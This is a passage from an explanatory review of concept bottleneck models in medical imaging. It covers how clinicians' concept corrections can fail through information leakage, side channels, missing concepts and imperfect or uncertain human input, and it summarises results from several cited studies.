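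Once tests have identified a misleading concept, a developer can switch it off for every patient. He, Tang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* to adapt a model to a new hospital or imaging device without retraining it. The new site supplies a few images for each diagnosis, typically four, labeled with the diagnosis but not with concepts. For each diagnosis, the program compares the concept values on these images with the averages and spreads stored at the original site, and flags concepts that have become much less stable. It zeroes any concept flagged for more than half of the diagnoses. If a concept is flagged for fewer, and patients with one of those diagnoses usually have the finding, the program doubles the concept's value.

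On a new collection of skin images, masking raised one model's accuracy from 65.7% to 70.3%, while its accuracy on the original data fell only from 75.3% to 74.5%. Fine-tuning on twice as many images gave a similar 69.7% on the new collection but reduced accuracy on the original data to 61.4%. Masking did much worse on white blood cells from a laboratory with different staining. In the weakest case, it raised the F1 score from 10.2 to 22.9 out of 100, but fine-tuning raised it to 75.8.

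A reviewer for the MICCAI conference recommended rejecting the paper partly because of that gap. He and colleagues replied that fine-tuning had hurt performance on the original data, and that correcting more concepts kept improving the masked skin models but brought little or no benefit to the fine-tuned ones. The second point is stronger for a hospital that wants clinicians to correct concepts. The first matters less if the hospital uses only the new device, because it can leave the original model in place elsewhere. An F1 score of 22.9 is still too low for clinical use.

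The concept values are probabilities, so doubling them can push them outside the range f received in training, as when a finding at 0.7 becomes 1.4. Masking a finding also removes it from the prediction for patients who have it. He and colleagues limit this by not masking any concept that a user has corrected.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a concept layer to a trained network and let users *prune* a concept by setting its weight for one label to zero. If f is linear, this has the same effect on that label's score as zeroing the concept for every case. The researchers trained models on misleading data, such as photographs in which every keyboard had a cat beside it, and tested them on keyboards without cats.

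Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, each edited nine such models. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected label and removed any that made no sense to them. This took 34 seconds per model on average.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.620 |
| Random pruning of as many concepts | 0.604 |
| Pruning by the volunteers | 0.719 |
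| Pruning with access to test results | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuning on data like the test data | 0.824 |

The volunteers recovered about half of the benefit of fine-tuning without any new data. Their task was easier than a clinician's would be. Anyone can see that a model doesn't need to look for a cat to recognize a keyboard, but deciding whether an ovarian model should use a particular texture takes expertise and perhaps new data.

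Pruning works less reliably if the model has a side channel. In a separate experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues pruned a concept they knew was misleading and rescaled the remaining weights. Accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in the plain model, but by only 5.8 in a version where f also received the original image features. They suggest that those features still contained information about the pruned concept.

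### Removing a concept and retraining the model

Researchers sometimes remove a concept before training instead of zeroing it afterward. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with IBUS in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*. They developed and tested the system on 9,941 patients from 20 datasets. Radiologists enter BI-RADS descriptors of a lesion, and IBUS combines them with image features to predict cancer. It isn't a strict concept bottleneck model, because the image also affects the prediction without passing through the concepts.

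The team removed one group of descriptors at a time and retrained the system. The full system had an AUROC of 0.824 across 14 test datasets. Removing the margin descriptors caused the largest drop, to 0.781. Sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell significantly whichever group they removed, but specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly identified) changed significantly only when they removed the margin descriptors.

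Retraining without a descriptor measures what it adds to everything else the system can learn from, while zeroing it measures how much a finished model depends on it. The two results can differ widely if, for example, margin and shape always agree in the training data and f has put all its weight on the margin. Zeroing the margin would ruin the predictions, but a model retrained without it would use the shape and lose nothing. In IBUS, the retrained system could also recover some information about the margin from the image, so the drop of 0.043 reflects what the system could not replace.

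Zhong and colleagues also removed single descriptors from two cases. Removing "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of cancer for a malignant lesion by 0.744. Removing "hypoechoic", meaning darker than the surrounding tissue, raised the probability for a benign lesion by 0.333 and made the prediction wrong. These cases suggest what might happen if a radiologist left out a descriptor. The retraining results don't show this, but they would be more useful to a department deciding whether its radiologists should record the margin at all.

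## Why a true correction can fail to help

Correcting a finding that strongly affects a model's predictions, as the margin did in IBUS, can still make them worse. This can happen even when the clinician is right and the software enters a sensible value. There are four main causes. The old value may have held extra information (*leakage*) that the correction erases. Information may also reach the prediction through a side channel that the correction doesn't change. The finding that decides the case may be missing from the model's list, or the image may be unlike those in the training data.

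### How a clean "yes" can erase information

An invented example shows how leakage works. Suppose that 100 breast lesions all have suspicious margins and that half of them are cancers. Since the margin is the same in every lesion, its true value can't help to tell the cancers from the rest. But the developers trained g and f jointly, and g now returns a probability of 0.9 for a suspicious margin when other features of the image point to cancer, and 0.7 when they don't. Both values are above one half, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor uses the difference:

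score = 10 × (margin − 0.8).

| Lesion | Predicted margin | Probability of cancer | After the radiologist confirms the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9 | 73% | 88% |
| Benign | 0.7 | 27% | 88% |

Before any correction, the model classifies all 100 lesions correctly, using the difference between margin scores of 0.7 and 0.9. When the radiologist confirms that a margin is suspicious, the software replaces the score with 1. This removes the difference, so every lesion gets an 88% probability of cancer and accuracy falls to 50%, even though all her answers are true and she never disagrees with the model.

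Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept values can hold more information than the concepts themselves. They attributed this to joint training, which rewards g for passing on anything that helps predict the label, and suggested training g without the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found that concept values still hold extra information when g is trained this way.

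In one experiment, researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and defined two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers first trained g to predict only the concepts, then trained f to predict odd or even from g's probabilities. The resulting model was 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The probability g gives that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so it also reflects other differences between digits. Even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked information in this way, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

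A medical model could mislead its users in the same way. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a predicted probability of tremor could be a strong indicator of Parkinson's disease in a model even if tremor itself was only weakly correlated with the disease in the data.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the label was positive if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. A network given the true values of these two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 0.999, because its two concept values also carried information about the third number. If a user overwrote both with the true values, the model could do no better than about 0.875.

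### Measuring leakage and reducing it

Current definitions of leakage use *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives two conditions. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the label. A concept has *task leakage* if

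I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

and *inter-concept leakage* if, for some other concept j,

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

In the invented example, the true margin gives no information about the label, while the predicted margin gives one bit, enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Real concept values are continuous and often consist of many numbers, so researchers can only estimate these quantities, as Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) do in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*.

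Huang and colleagues measure a related property, whether the parts of the network that support a concept form a single group devoted to it. On the bird data, the concept embedding model had the highest concept accuracy of their three models (91.5%) but the lowest score on this measure (0.362, compared with 0.500 for the standard model). These results come from single training runs, but they are still a reason not to treat high concept accuracy as proof of clean concept values.

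The most direct remedy is to pass f only *hard* concepts, which are yes-or-no values instead of probabilities. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on synthetic data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A model that passed probabilities to f still achieved high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

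Hard concepts also discard the model's legitimate uncertainty about a finding. The same work recovered some of it by repeating the hard predictions with random parts of the network switched off, which improved accuracy when concepts were ambiguous or overlapped. Hard concepts are only a partial fix, because many yes-or-no values can together encode a good deal about an image. Mahinpei and colleagues found this with even a modest number of random hard concepts on images of digits.

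In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed two changes, adding a side channel and predicting the concepts one after another so that each estimate can take account of the earlier ones. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, object that the side channel makes corrections less effective and that predicting concepts in sequence mixes them together. In the 2026 paper's comparison on birds, the sequential design identified 76.1% of species, compared with 65.0% for a standard joint model with hard concepts.

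Galliamov and colleagues instead add a penalty during training for information about the image that the concept values don't need. Training maximises

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where X is the image, Z the network's internal features, C the concept layer and Y the label. The first two terms reward concept values that reflect the network's features and predict the label. The third penalises everything the concept values reveal about the image, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The team developed two ways of approximating the objective, and both can be added to existing designs.

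Both versions improved species accuracy for every model tested on birds, by 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points. Results on animal photographs were mixed, with some models losing up to 1.3 points. Leakage can itself raise accuracy, so better accuracy is not evidence of less leakage. Galliamov and colleagues also report substantially lower leakage and more predictable corrections, which are more relevant to clinicians. The penalty does not distinguish unwanted information from information that a missing concept would have supplied, so it may remove something useful if the concept list is incomplete.

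Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because few real lists of concepts are complete. A list is complete only if the image adds almost no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes allowing leakage but training the model to predict well when every concept has been corrected.

Whether this works for corrections depends on where the extra information is. In the breast example, it was in the number that the radiologist overwrote, so the correction erased it. If it is somewhere the correction doesn't change, f can still use it, but then the clinician can't reconstruct a prediction from the findings she sees. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of findings, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong, because in a strict bottleneck with hard concepts the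 listed findings completely determine the prediction, even if the prediction is poor.

### Side channels that a correction does not reach

If ψ(x) stands for what reaches f through a side channel, the prediction is

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x)).

A correction changes ĉ but not ψ(x). Suppose the linear breast model from earlier also had an unnamed input that added 3.0 to the score of the lesion with the smooth margin. The predicted probability of cancer would start at 96% instead of 52%. Changing the margin's logit from 1.5 to −2.0 would lower it to 57%, compared with 6% without the unnamed input. If the unnamed input reflects a real sign of cancer, 57% may be the better estimate. But if it reflects a scanner artefact, the radiologist can't remove its effect by correcting findings.

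In a strict bottleneck, two patients with identical concept values always get the same prediction. A tester can therefore test for a side channel by entering the same complete list of findings for two patients. If the predictions differ, some information is bypassing the list. Concept embeddings can fail this test too, because the vector that a correction selects comes from the image. Another sign of a side channel is that true corrections bring little benefit, as in the breast ultrasound model that had one.

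Adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck does not reliably separate the named concepts from other information. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with their three numbers, the extra unit did not consistently represent the missing concept, and in some runs it held information about the named ones.

### Leakage poisoning on unfamiliar images

Side channels are a greater risk when images differ from those used in training. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on clean photographs and tested corrections on copies with random black and white pixels. For a standard concept bottleneck model, accuracy on the noisy images rose with each correction until it matched accuracy on the clean ones. For a concept embedding model, accuracy remained significantly lower on the noisy images than on the clean ones, even after a program had corrected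 every concept.

The difference comes from what a correction writes. In the standard model, it writes the same constant for every image, so after enough corrections f no longer receives anything the noise has affected. In the embedding model, it selects a vector that comes from the noisy image. This vector is unlike anything f received in training and degrades the prediction after the correction. The team calls this *leakage poisoning*.

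Avoiding side channels altogether can reduce accuracy. With only a quarter of the bird concepts available, the standard model identified the species in 56.5% of clean photographs and the embedding model in 74.4%. A developer with an incomplete concept list therefore has to choose between accuracy on familiar images and reliable corrections on unfamiliar ones.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a compromise called MixCEM. It gives each concept j a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image, and adds an adjustment computed from the image:

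vⱼ = v̄ⱼ + (1 − Hⱼ) rⱼ(x).

Here v̄ⱼ is the fixed vector, rⱼ(x) is the adjustment, and Hⱼ is the entropy of the model's concept estimate. The adjustment disappears when the estimated probability is 0.5, and about 53% of it remains at 0.9. The team reduces the adjustment as uncertainty rises because concept estimates become less certain on unfamiliar images, which they observed on noisy photographs. Training also switches off adjustments at random and penalises errors in predictions made from true concept values using only the fixed vectors.

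With corrections, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models that let extra information through, both on noisy images and on images altered by blurring and other changes. But when the concept list was incomplete, corrections did not always restore the accuracy it had on clean images. Without corrections, its accuracy on the incomplete bird task fell from 74.5% on clean photographs to 29.7% when noise affected 5% of the pixels. The safeguard also depends on the network being uncertain. After a change of scanner, a network may be confident and wrong, and the adjustment would then stay in place. If an image is too degraded for a clinician to read, she can't correct the finding at all.

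The team also defines a minimum standard for corrections, *bounded intervenability*. After a user corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those concepts and no image. A hospital can roughly test this by training a simple classifier on recorded findings and comparing its accuracy with the corrected model's on scans from a new device. If the simple classifier does better, the image is making the corrected model less accurate.

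### Robots with a missing foot shape

A missing concept causes a simpler failure, since nobody can correct a finding that isn't on the list. This failure is hard to study on medical data because researchers rarely know which findings are missing. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a task with a known rule. The model classifies pictures of cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". Each robot has nine body parts that take one of two forms, such as a round or square head. The rule adds 6 points each for a closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It subtracts 3 for knees, 2 for elbows and 16.5 from every robot's score. A positive total usually means a Glorp, and a model that had every feature would be right 99% of the time.

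The models received images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which g could detect knees no better than chance. The team trained on 3,800 images, which included six of the ten foot designs, and tested on 10,000 images, which included all ten. An end-to-end network reached 88% accuracy.

The standard concept bottleneck model used either seven well-chosen concepts or a list of 12 that annotators might have drawn up from the training images. The longer list replaced "pointy feet" with the six foot designs that appeared in training. Three other lists used automated labels. The first had the same 12 concepts, labeled by CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. A language model wrote the second, and the third consisted of single words ranked by CLIP.

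A program made the corrections, but only for robots where new answers had more than a 20% chance of changing the prediction. The answers came from the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept, or a language model that saw a larger image of the robot. The table gives accuracy after the program corrected every concept on those robots.

| Concept list | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
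|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-chosen | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Incomplete, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

With the well-chosen list, true corrections raised the model's accuracy from below the end-to-end network's to four points above it. A single correction per robot produced nearly all of this gain (91.8%). With the incomplete list, the model remained about two points below the network even after all the corrections. The errors were concentrated in the 40% of robots with a foot design absent from training, where the model got 77% right, compared with 92% of the others. All six foot concepts are truly "no" for these robots, so the corrected list can't represent whether their feet are pointy.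 Errors that remain after every correction and cluster in one kind of case are a sign of a missing concept.

Models that pass extra image information to f could in principle have made up for the missing concept, but none of the three the team tested outperformed the end-to-end network. In the concept embedding model, the information was present, but f could not use it. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet predicted from the model's vectors whether the feet were pointy with 99% accuracy. A probe trained only on familiar feet, as f was, was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

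A true correction can fail to help a probabilistic model for a different reason. Training matches the model's vectors for "present" and "absent" to what g can detect, so the two are almost identical for a part that g can't detect, and correcting that part changes very little. When another rule made 87.5% of robots Glorps, the model called every robot a Glorp, and a single true correction per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%. The standard model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 97.3% after all corrections. If Drents were patients with a rare cancer, the probabilistic model would look accurate but give clinicians hardly any way to catch the cases it missed.

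The third model, the energy-based one, scored almost zero on two leakage measures, lower than any of the others. Before any correction, it predicts the label from the image, so its concept values don't need to carry extra information. After the first correction, it predicts from its concepts instead, and on the well-chosen list this switch reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%. A low leakage score therefore does not mean that a model's corrections are more reliable, and they still need to be tested.

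### Writing in the model's own answers

With CLIP's labels, true corrections reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, hardly better than guessing. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections with the model's own answers. For each selected concept, the program replaced the model's estimate with the value for "yes" if the estimate was above one half, and with the value for "no" otherwise. This test changes no answers, so any loss of accuracy comes from replacing the graded estimate. The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, among the robots selected for correction.

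| Model and concept list | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, well-chosen | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Concept embeddings, well-chosen | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Label-free model, labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Label-free model, written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |

The first column shows how many points were lost by replacing the estimates, and the difference between the columns shows how many points true answers added. For the embedding model, true answers added 34.4 points, more than making up for the 16.4 lost. For the automated lists, true answers either made no difference or lowered the score further. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models relied on leakage, which any correction destroys.

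Leakage is the most likely explanation, but the setups being compared differ in more than their labels. The tests on automated lists used a *label-free* model, which learns its concepts from CLIP's scores. Its corrections follow the percentile rule, which may have supplied unsuitable values. A tester can check this by repeating the test with several pairs of values for "yes" and "no". If accuracy falls with every pair, f depends on the finer differences that the correction removes.

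Results on real images were similar. On Derm7pt, a set of skin lesion images in which clinicians labelled seven concepts, correcting every concept raised a standard model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model started at 69.7%, dropped to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image and returned to 68.8% once every concept was corrected. On photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the standard model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and reduced the label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%, though each bird model was trained only once. Before any corrections, the label-free model would have looked like the better choice on both datasets.

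### Equal accuracy, unequal help

On the well-chosen and incomplete lists, the simulated expert and the language model each answered about 80% of the questions correctly. But the expert's answers recovered 42% of the gain from true values, while the language model's answers recovered only 11%. On the well-chosen list, the language model's answers made the predictions slightly worse.

The difference came from one concept, knees. The standard model needed correction on knees most often, and the language model was right about them only half the time, while the expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts. With one correction per robot on the well-chosen list, swapping the expert's and the language model's answers on knees alone lowered accuracy with the expert from 88.6% to 84.0% and raised accuracy with the language model from 83.9% to 88.5%. Swapping any other single concept changed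 accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Before relying on a person or program for corrections, a hospital should therefore measure that person's or program's accuracy on each finding separately, starting with the findings the model gets wrong most often.

Asking the expert more questions did not help either. On the well-chosen list, accuracy was 88.6% when the expert answered one question per robot and 86.0% when the expert answered all of them, because an expert who is wrong a fifth of the time also overwrites some of the model's correct estimates.

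Developers can also remove the benefit of corrections by accident. Some restrict the weights in f to match expert knowledge, for example by preventing a sign of disease from lowering the predicted risk. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight for knees to be zero or positive, although its true value was negative, and training set it to zero. Correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one to two points, compared with about eight without the restriction, because knees had been the most useful concept to correct and the corrected value no longer had any effect. Before corrections, the restriction looked harmless. Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy without corrections improved because f now ignored a concept that g could not detect.

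### What a clinician can notice and what only a test reveals

Clinicians have the best chance of noticing a missing concept, because they may see something important on a scan and find no field for it. Software can help by flagging cases where every option in a group is absent, as with the robots' unfamiliar feet. A clinician may also notice that images from a new scanner look different or that the model suddenly gets many findings wrong, but she can't tell from these signs whether her corrections fully repair the predictions.

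Side channels are harder to notice. A radiologist might become suspicious if she corrects several findings and the prediction barely moves, but the remaining findings could also explain that. Developers know from the design whether a side channel exists, so they can disclose it, but they need a test to learn how strongly it affects predictions. Reading the weights or running a test override reveals a weight of zero, but an ordinary accuracy check can miss its effect on corrections.

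Leakage is the hardest of these failures to detect in use. In the breast example, confirming a suspicious margin raised a benign lesion's predicted probability of cancer from 27% to 88%. This would look reasonable to the radiologist, who has just confirmed a sign of cancer. She sees one patient at a time and usually doesn't yet know the diagnosis, so she can't tell that such confirmations make the model less accurate overall.

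Entering the model's own answers as corrections can reveal the problem before clinicians start using the system. For this test, a hospital needs no concept labels, only past scans with known outcomes, such as biopsy results. Testing whether true corrections help enough to outweigh the loss also requires recorded findings, but a few hundred annotated patients may be enough for a first estimate.

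## When the person correcting the concept is wrong or unsure

Most published gains from correction assume a person who is always right, but clinicians sometimes misread a scan or can't tell what it shows.

A model that responds well to true values also tends to respond to false ones. *REC-CBM* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model that grades written answers. True corrections made its grades more accurate, while wrong or random values made them less accurate. On one dataset with three-level concepts, deliberately wrong values reduced accuracy more than random ones, because a random value sometimes matched the original level or was next to it. Similarly, a radiologist who rates a bone spur one grade too high will probably do less harm than one who reports a severe spur in a healthy joint.

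### When an override is more likely right than the prediction

Take a finding that is either present or absent. The clinician judges it correctly with probability q and the model with probability p, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The clinician is right and the model wrong with probability q(1 − p), and the reverse happens with probability p(1 − q). In a disagreement, the clinician is therefore right with probability

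q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

Suppose the clinician is right 80% of the time and the model 91%. Over 1,000 findings they disagree on 254, and the clinician is right about 72 of these, or 28%. If she overrides the model at every disagreement, all the final answers are hers, so concept accuracy falls from 91% to 80%. If the model were right only 70% of the time, she would be right in 63% of disagreements. She is right in more than half of disagreements if, and only if, she is more accurate than the model overall.

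Clinicians don't have to override every concept they disagree with, though. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time overall may be right far more often about the findings she feels sure enough to change, and q should be her accuracy on those findings.

### Shared errors, uneven accuracy and extra information

The clinician's and the model's errors will often be correlated, because a poor image can mislead both. In the example, the model gets 90 findings wrong and the clinician 200. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 18 findings, so she can catch the model's other 72 mistakes. If they are both wrong on 60, she can catch only 30, and she is right in 18% of disagreements. Against the 70% model, the same kind of overlap makes her right in a larger share of disagreements, but she still catches fewer mistakes. Shared errors don't change which of the two is more accurate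 overall.

*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) offers evidence of such overlap in skin images. Dermatologists were less accurate on images that AI models had misclassified than on control images. They also agreed less with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two readers) of 0.275 on the misclassified images and 0.456 on the controls. Wrong labels probably don't explain this, because tissue examination had confirmed the diagnosis for 245 of the 254 misclassified images whose labels could be traced to a source. The study concerned diagnoses, so the overlap for individual findings could differ.

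Accuracy also varies between findings, which is why two simulated interveners with the same 80% average helped the robot classifier to such different degrees. It varies between cases too. Suppose the 91% model is right about 98% of 800 clear scans but only 63% of 200 scans from a new device, while the clinician is right about 80% of both. When they disagree, she is right 8% of the time on the clear scans and 70% of the time on scans from the new device. Under a rule based on the averages, she would never override the model. If she instead overrides it only on scans from the new device, concept accuracy rises from 91% to 94%.

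A clinician may also know something that isn't in the image. If an earlier scan or a physical examination lets her judge a finding with 99% accuracy, she is right in 91% of her disagreements with the model that is 91% accurate. Outside information helps in this way only if it is about the finding itself. A family history of breast cancer raises a patient's risk but doesn't make a smooth margin irregular, so a radiologist who marks the margin as suspicious for that reason gives f a false finding. She should take the history into account in her own diagnosis instead.

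### How often clinicians agree about findings

A hospital rarely knows q, but agreement between clinicians gives a rough idea of it. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists in Madrid examined the same 200 magnified images of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas. One had more than ten years of experience with such images, two had more than five and two had less than five. Their agreement on most features had a kappa between 0.3 and 0.5.

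Kappa can be converted into accuracy under strong assumptions. If a finding is present in half of the lesions, and all readers are equally accurate and make independent errors, then

kappa = (2q − 1)².

The table applies this conversion to four of the features, then uses the disagreement formula. The last three columns are illustrations, not measurements.

| Feature | Kappa | Implied accuracy of one reader | Reader right in a disagreement with a 91% model | With a 70% model |
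|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 | 87% | 40% | 74% |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 82% | 32% | 67% |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 80% | 28% | 63% |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 | 61% | 13% | 40% |

Kappa measures agreement between readers, so readers who tend to make the same mistakes look more accurate than they are. Kappa also depends on how common the finding is in the sample, which makes studies hard to compare. In *Dermoscopy of Melanomas on the Trunk and Extremities in Asians*, two observers reached kappa values between 0.554 and 0.804 on a list of findings that included blue-white veils and atypical pigment networks. A hospital therefore has to measure agreement among its own clinicians.

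Agreement on knee X-rays is better. *Development of a Rapid Cartilage Damage Quantification Method* reports a kappa of 0.70 to 0.88 for the Osteoarthritis Initiative's readings of the overall grade and of narrowing on the outer side of the joint. *Bone shape mediates the relationship between sex and incident knee osteoarthritis* reports 0.7 for the overall grade. Neither figure covers the bone spur readings in Koh's knee model, which a single radiologist made.

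Clinicians can find it harder to agree on more detailed concepts. *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024) describes a system that explains its grading of prostate tissue with named features. The pathologists who labelled the training images agreed less as the explanations became more detailed. A developer who splits "suspicious margin" into several types gives f more information but may get less reliable corrections.

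Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues recommend that diagnostic rules for non-experts use only features that most dermatologists can identify easily. The same advice applies to choosing concepts for clinicians to correct. A feature with a kappa of 0.05 may still help g and f predict melanoma, but there is little reason to ask anyone to correct it.

### What a true value means when experts disagree

A biopsy can show whether a lesion is cancer, but there is often no comparable test for whether its margin looks irregular. In those cases, the "true" value comes from the dataset's labelling procedure, such as one reader's opinion, a majority vote or a panel's decision.

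The choice of whose labels to train on affects the model. *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024) compared dermatologists' labels for seven visual signs of this skin cancer. On 204 images, two of the dermatologists differed on an average of 0.82 signs per image. An AI tool trained on one dermatologist's labels detected different signs from one trained on combined labels.

When a model learns from a single reader's labels, as the breast ultrasound model of Bunnell and colleagues did, a second radiologist's correction can count as a mistake only because she uses a different threshold. The correction can still do harm, because f learned how much a "suspicious" margin matters from the first reader's use of the word. If the second radiologist applies the word to milder irregularities, f will give her answer too much weight. Written definitions, example images, and training on labels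 from several readers can reduce the problem.

Comparisons of p and q can also favour the model. If the same reader labelled the training and test data, the model could learn that reader's habits from thousands of examples that other clinicians have not seen. A fairer comparison would measure the model and the clinicians against the consensus of a panel whose members neither labelled the training data nor took part in the test.

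The species-wide labels in the bird dataset cause a similar problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) found that they matched the original labels for each photograph only about 82–84% of the time, even among labels that annotators were certain about. Some attributes typical of a species weren't visible in a given photograph, while others were visible but excluded from the species-wide labels by majority vote. Someone who reproduced the photograph's own labels perfectly would therefore seem wrong about one time in six.

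### What happens when people give uncertain answers

People are often unsure when they correct a concept. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied how models respond to this uncertainty, first with simulated answers and then with answers from people. They tested standard concept bottleneck models and concept embedding models, and let corrections take any value between 0 and 1.

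In the first simulation, every example had ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. The concepts were the individual digits, and the label was the number of 1s. A setting δ controlled the uncertainty. The program drew a random value between 0 and δ for each 0, and between 1 − δ and 1 for each 1. At δ = 0.6, about a sixth of the values fall on the wrong side of 0.5, so they are wrong as well as uncertain.

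For models trained on labels with no uncertainty, even low uncertainty made corrections significantly less useful. The program also blurred each digit to match its value, so some of the loss on digits may have come from the images being harder to read. But corrections also became less useful on CheXpert chest X-rays when the team applied the same kind of uncertainty to the concept labels. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training was harmful.

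CheXpert also has "uncertain" labels, which make up about 5% of its annotations. Corrections helped less when these labels were set to zero than when they were set to a larger value, because f then received the same input for an uncertain finding as for an absent one. Software that stores "unsure" as zero would have the same problem.

The original bird annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that changing only the probability assigned to "probably" sometimes had a dramatic effect on accuracy after correction. The word also doesn't specify which alternatives the annotator was considering. Someone who thinks a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be wavering between dagger-shaped and pointed while being sure it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every beak shape could make corrections substantially less useful.

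To get more precise answers, the team recruited 89 people online. Each described two bird photographs by choosing the plausible options for all 28 groups of attributes and dragging a bar to set a probability for each option. This produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. About half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong.

Most participants gave reasonably accurate probabilities, but a few gave very inaccurate ones. On average, participants set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. Many answers also stayed at 50, where the bar started, so a form with preset values can distort what clinicians report. The team compared answers with the average for each species, so some apparent errors may be correct descriptions of unusual photographs.

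When a program entered these answers as corrections, some fixed a wrong species prediction and others made a right one wrong. This happened even when the program knew the true species and the person's answer before choosing each concept to correct. Training on uncertain labels reduced the harm but did not remove it. The participants were not clinicians, and they described photographs without seeing the model's estimates, so the experiment shows how imperfect answers affect a model but not how people decide to override one.

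### Learning when to ask an imperfect expert

The policies discussed earlier choose concepts by how uncertain or important the model's estimates are, so they would still select a finding that the clinician judges less accurately than the model does. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model to take the person's accuracy into account.

For each concept, their model can output "present", "absent" or "defer". If the output is "defer", the system asks a person and uses the answer. The final label has a "defer" option too, so the person can also make the diagnosis. The ideal training objective adds up a penalty for every concept and label:

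- If the model answers, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
- If the model defers, the penalty is λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong.

The developer sets λ, the penalty for deferring to a person, between 0 and 1. Under this objective, the model should defer only when the person's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than λ. With λ = 0.1 and a clinician who is right 80% of the time, that means deferring only where the model's chance of being right is below 70%. Computers can't minimise this objective directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a substitute. They prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original under certain conditions, including that f and g are trained independently.

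Training requires the person's answers as well as the true values, because the model has to learn where that person makes mistakes. A hospital would need clinicians to label a set of past scans for which it already had trusted findings. If a new radiologist makes different mistakes, the learned rule may not apply to them.

Deferral helped most when the concepts were incomplete. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the listed concepts could not separate some classes, such as deer and cats. When deferral carried no penalty, the model reached 98.4% accuracy while classifying 82% of the images itself. A version that could defer only concepts reached 90.7%, and one that could defer only the final label reached 91.9%. The final labels came from real annotators, but the simulated person was always right about the concepts.

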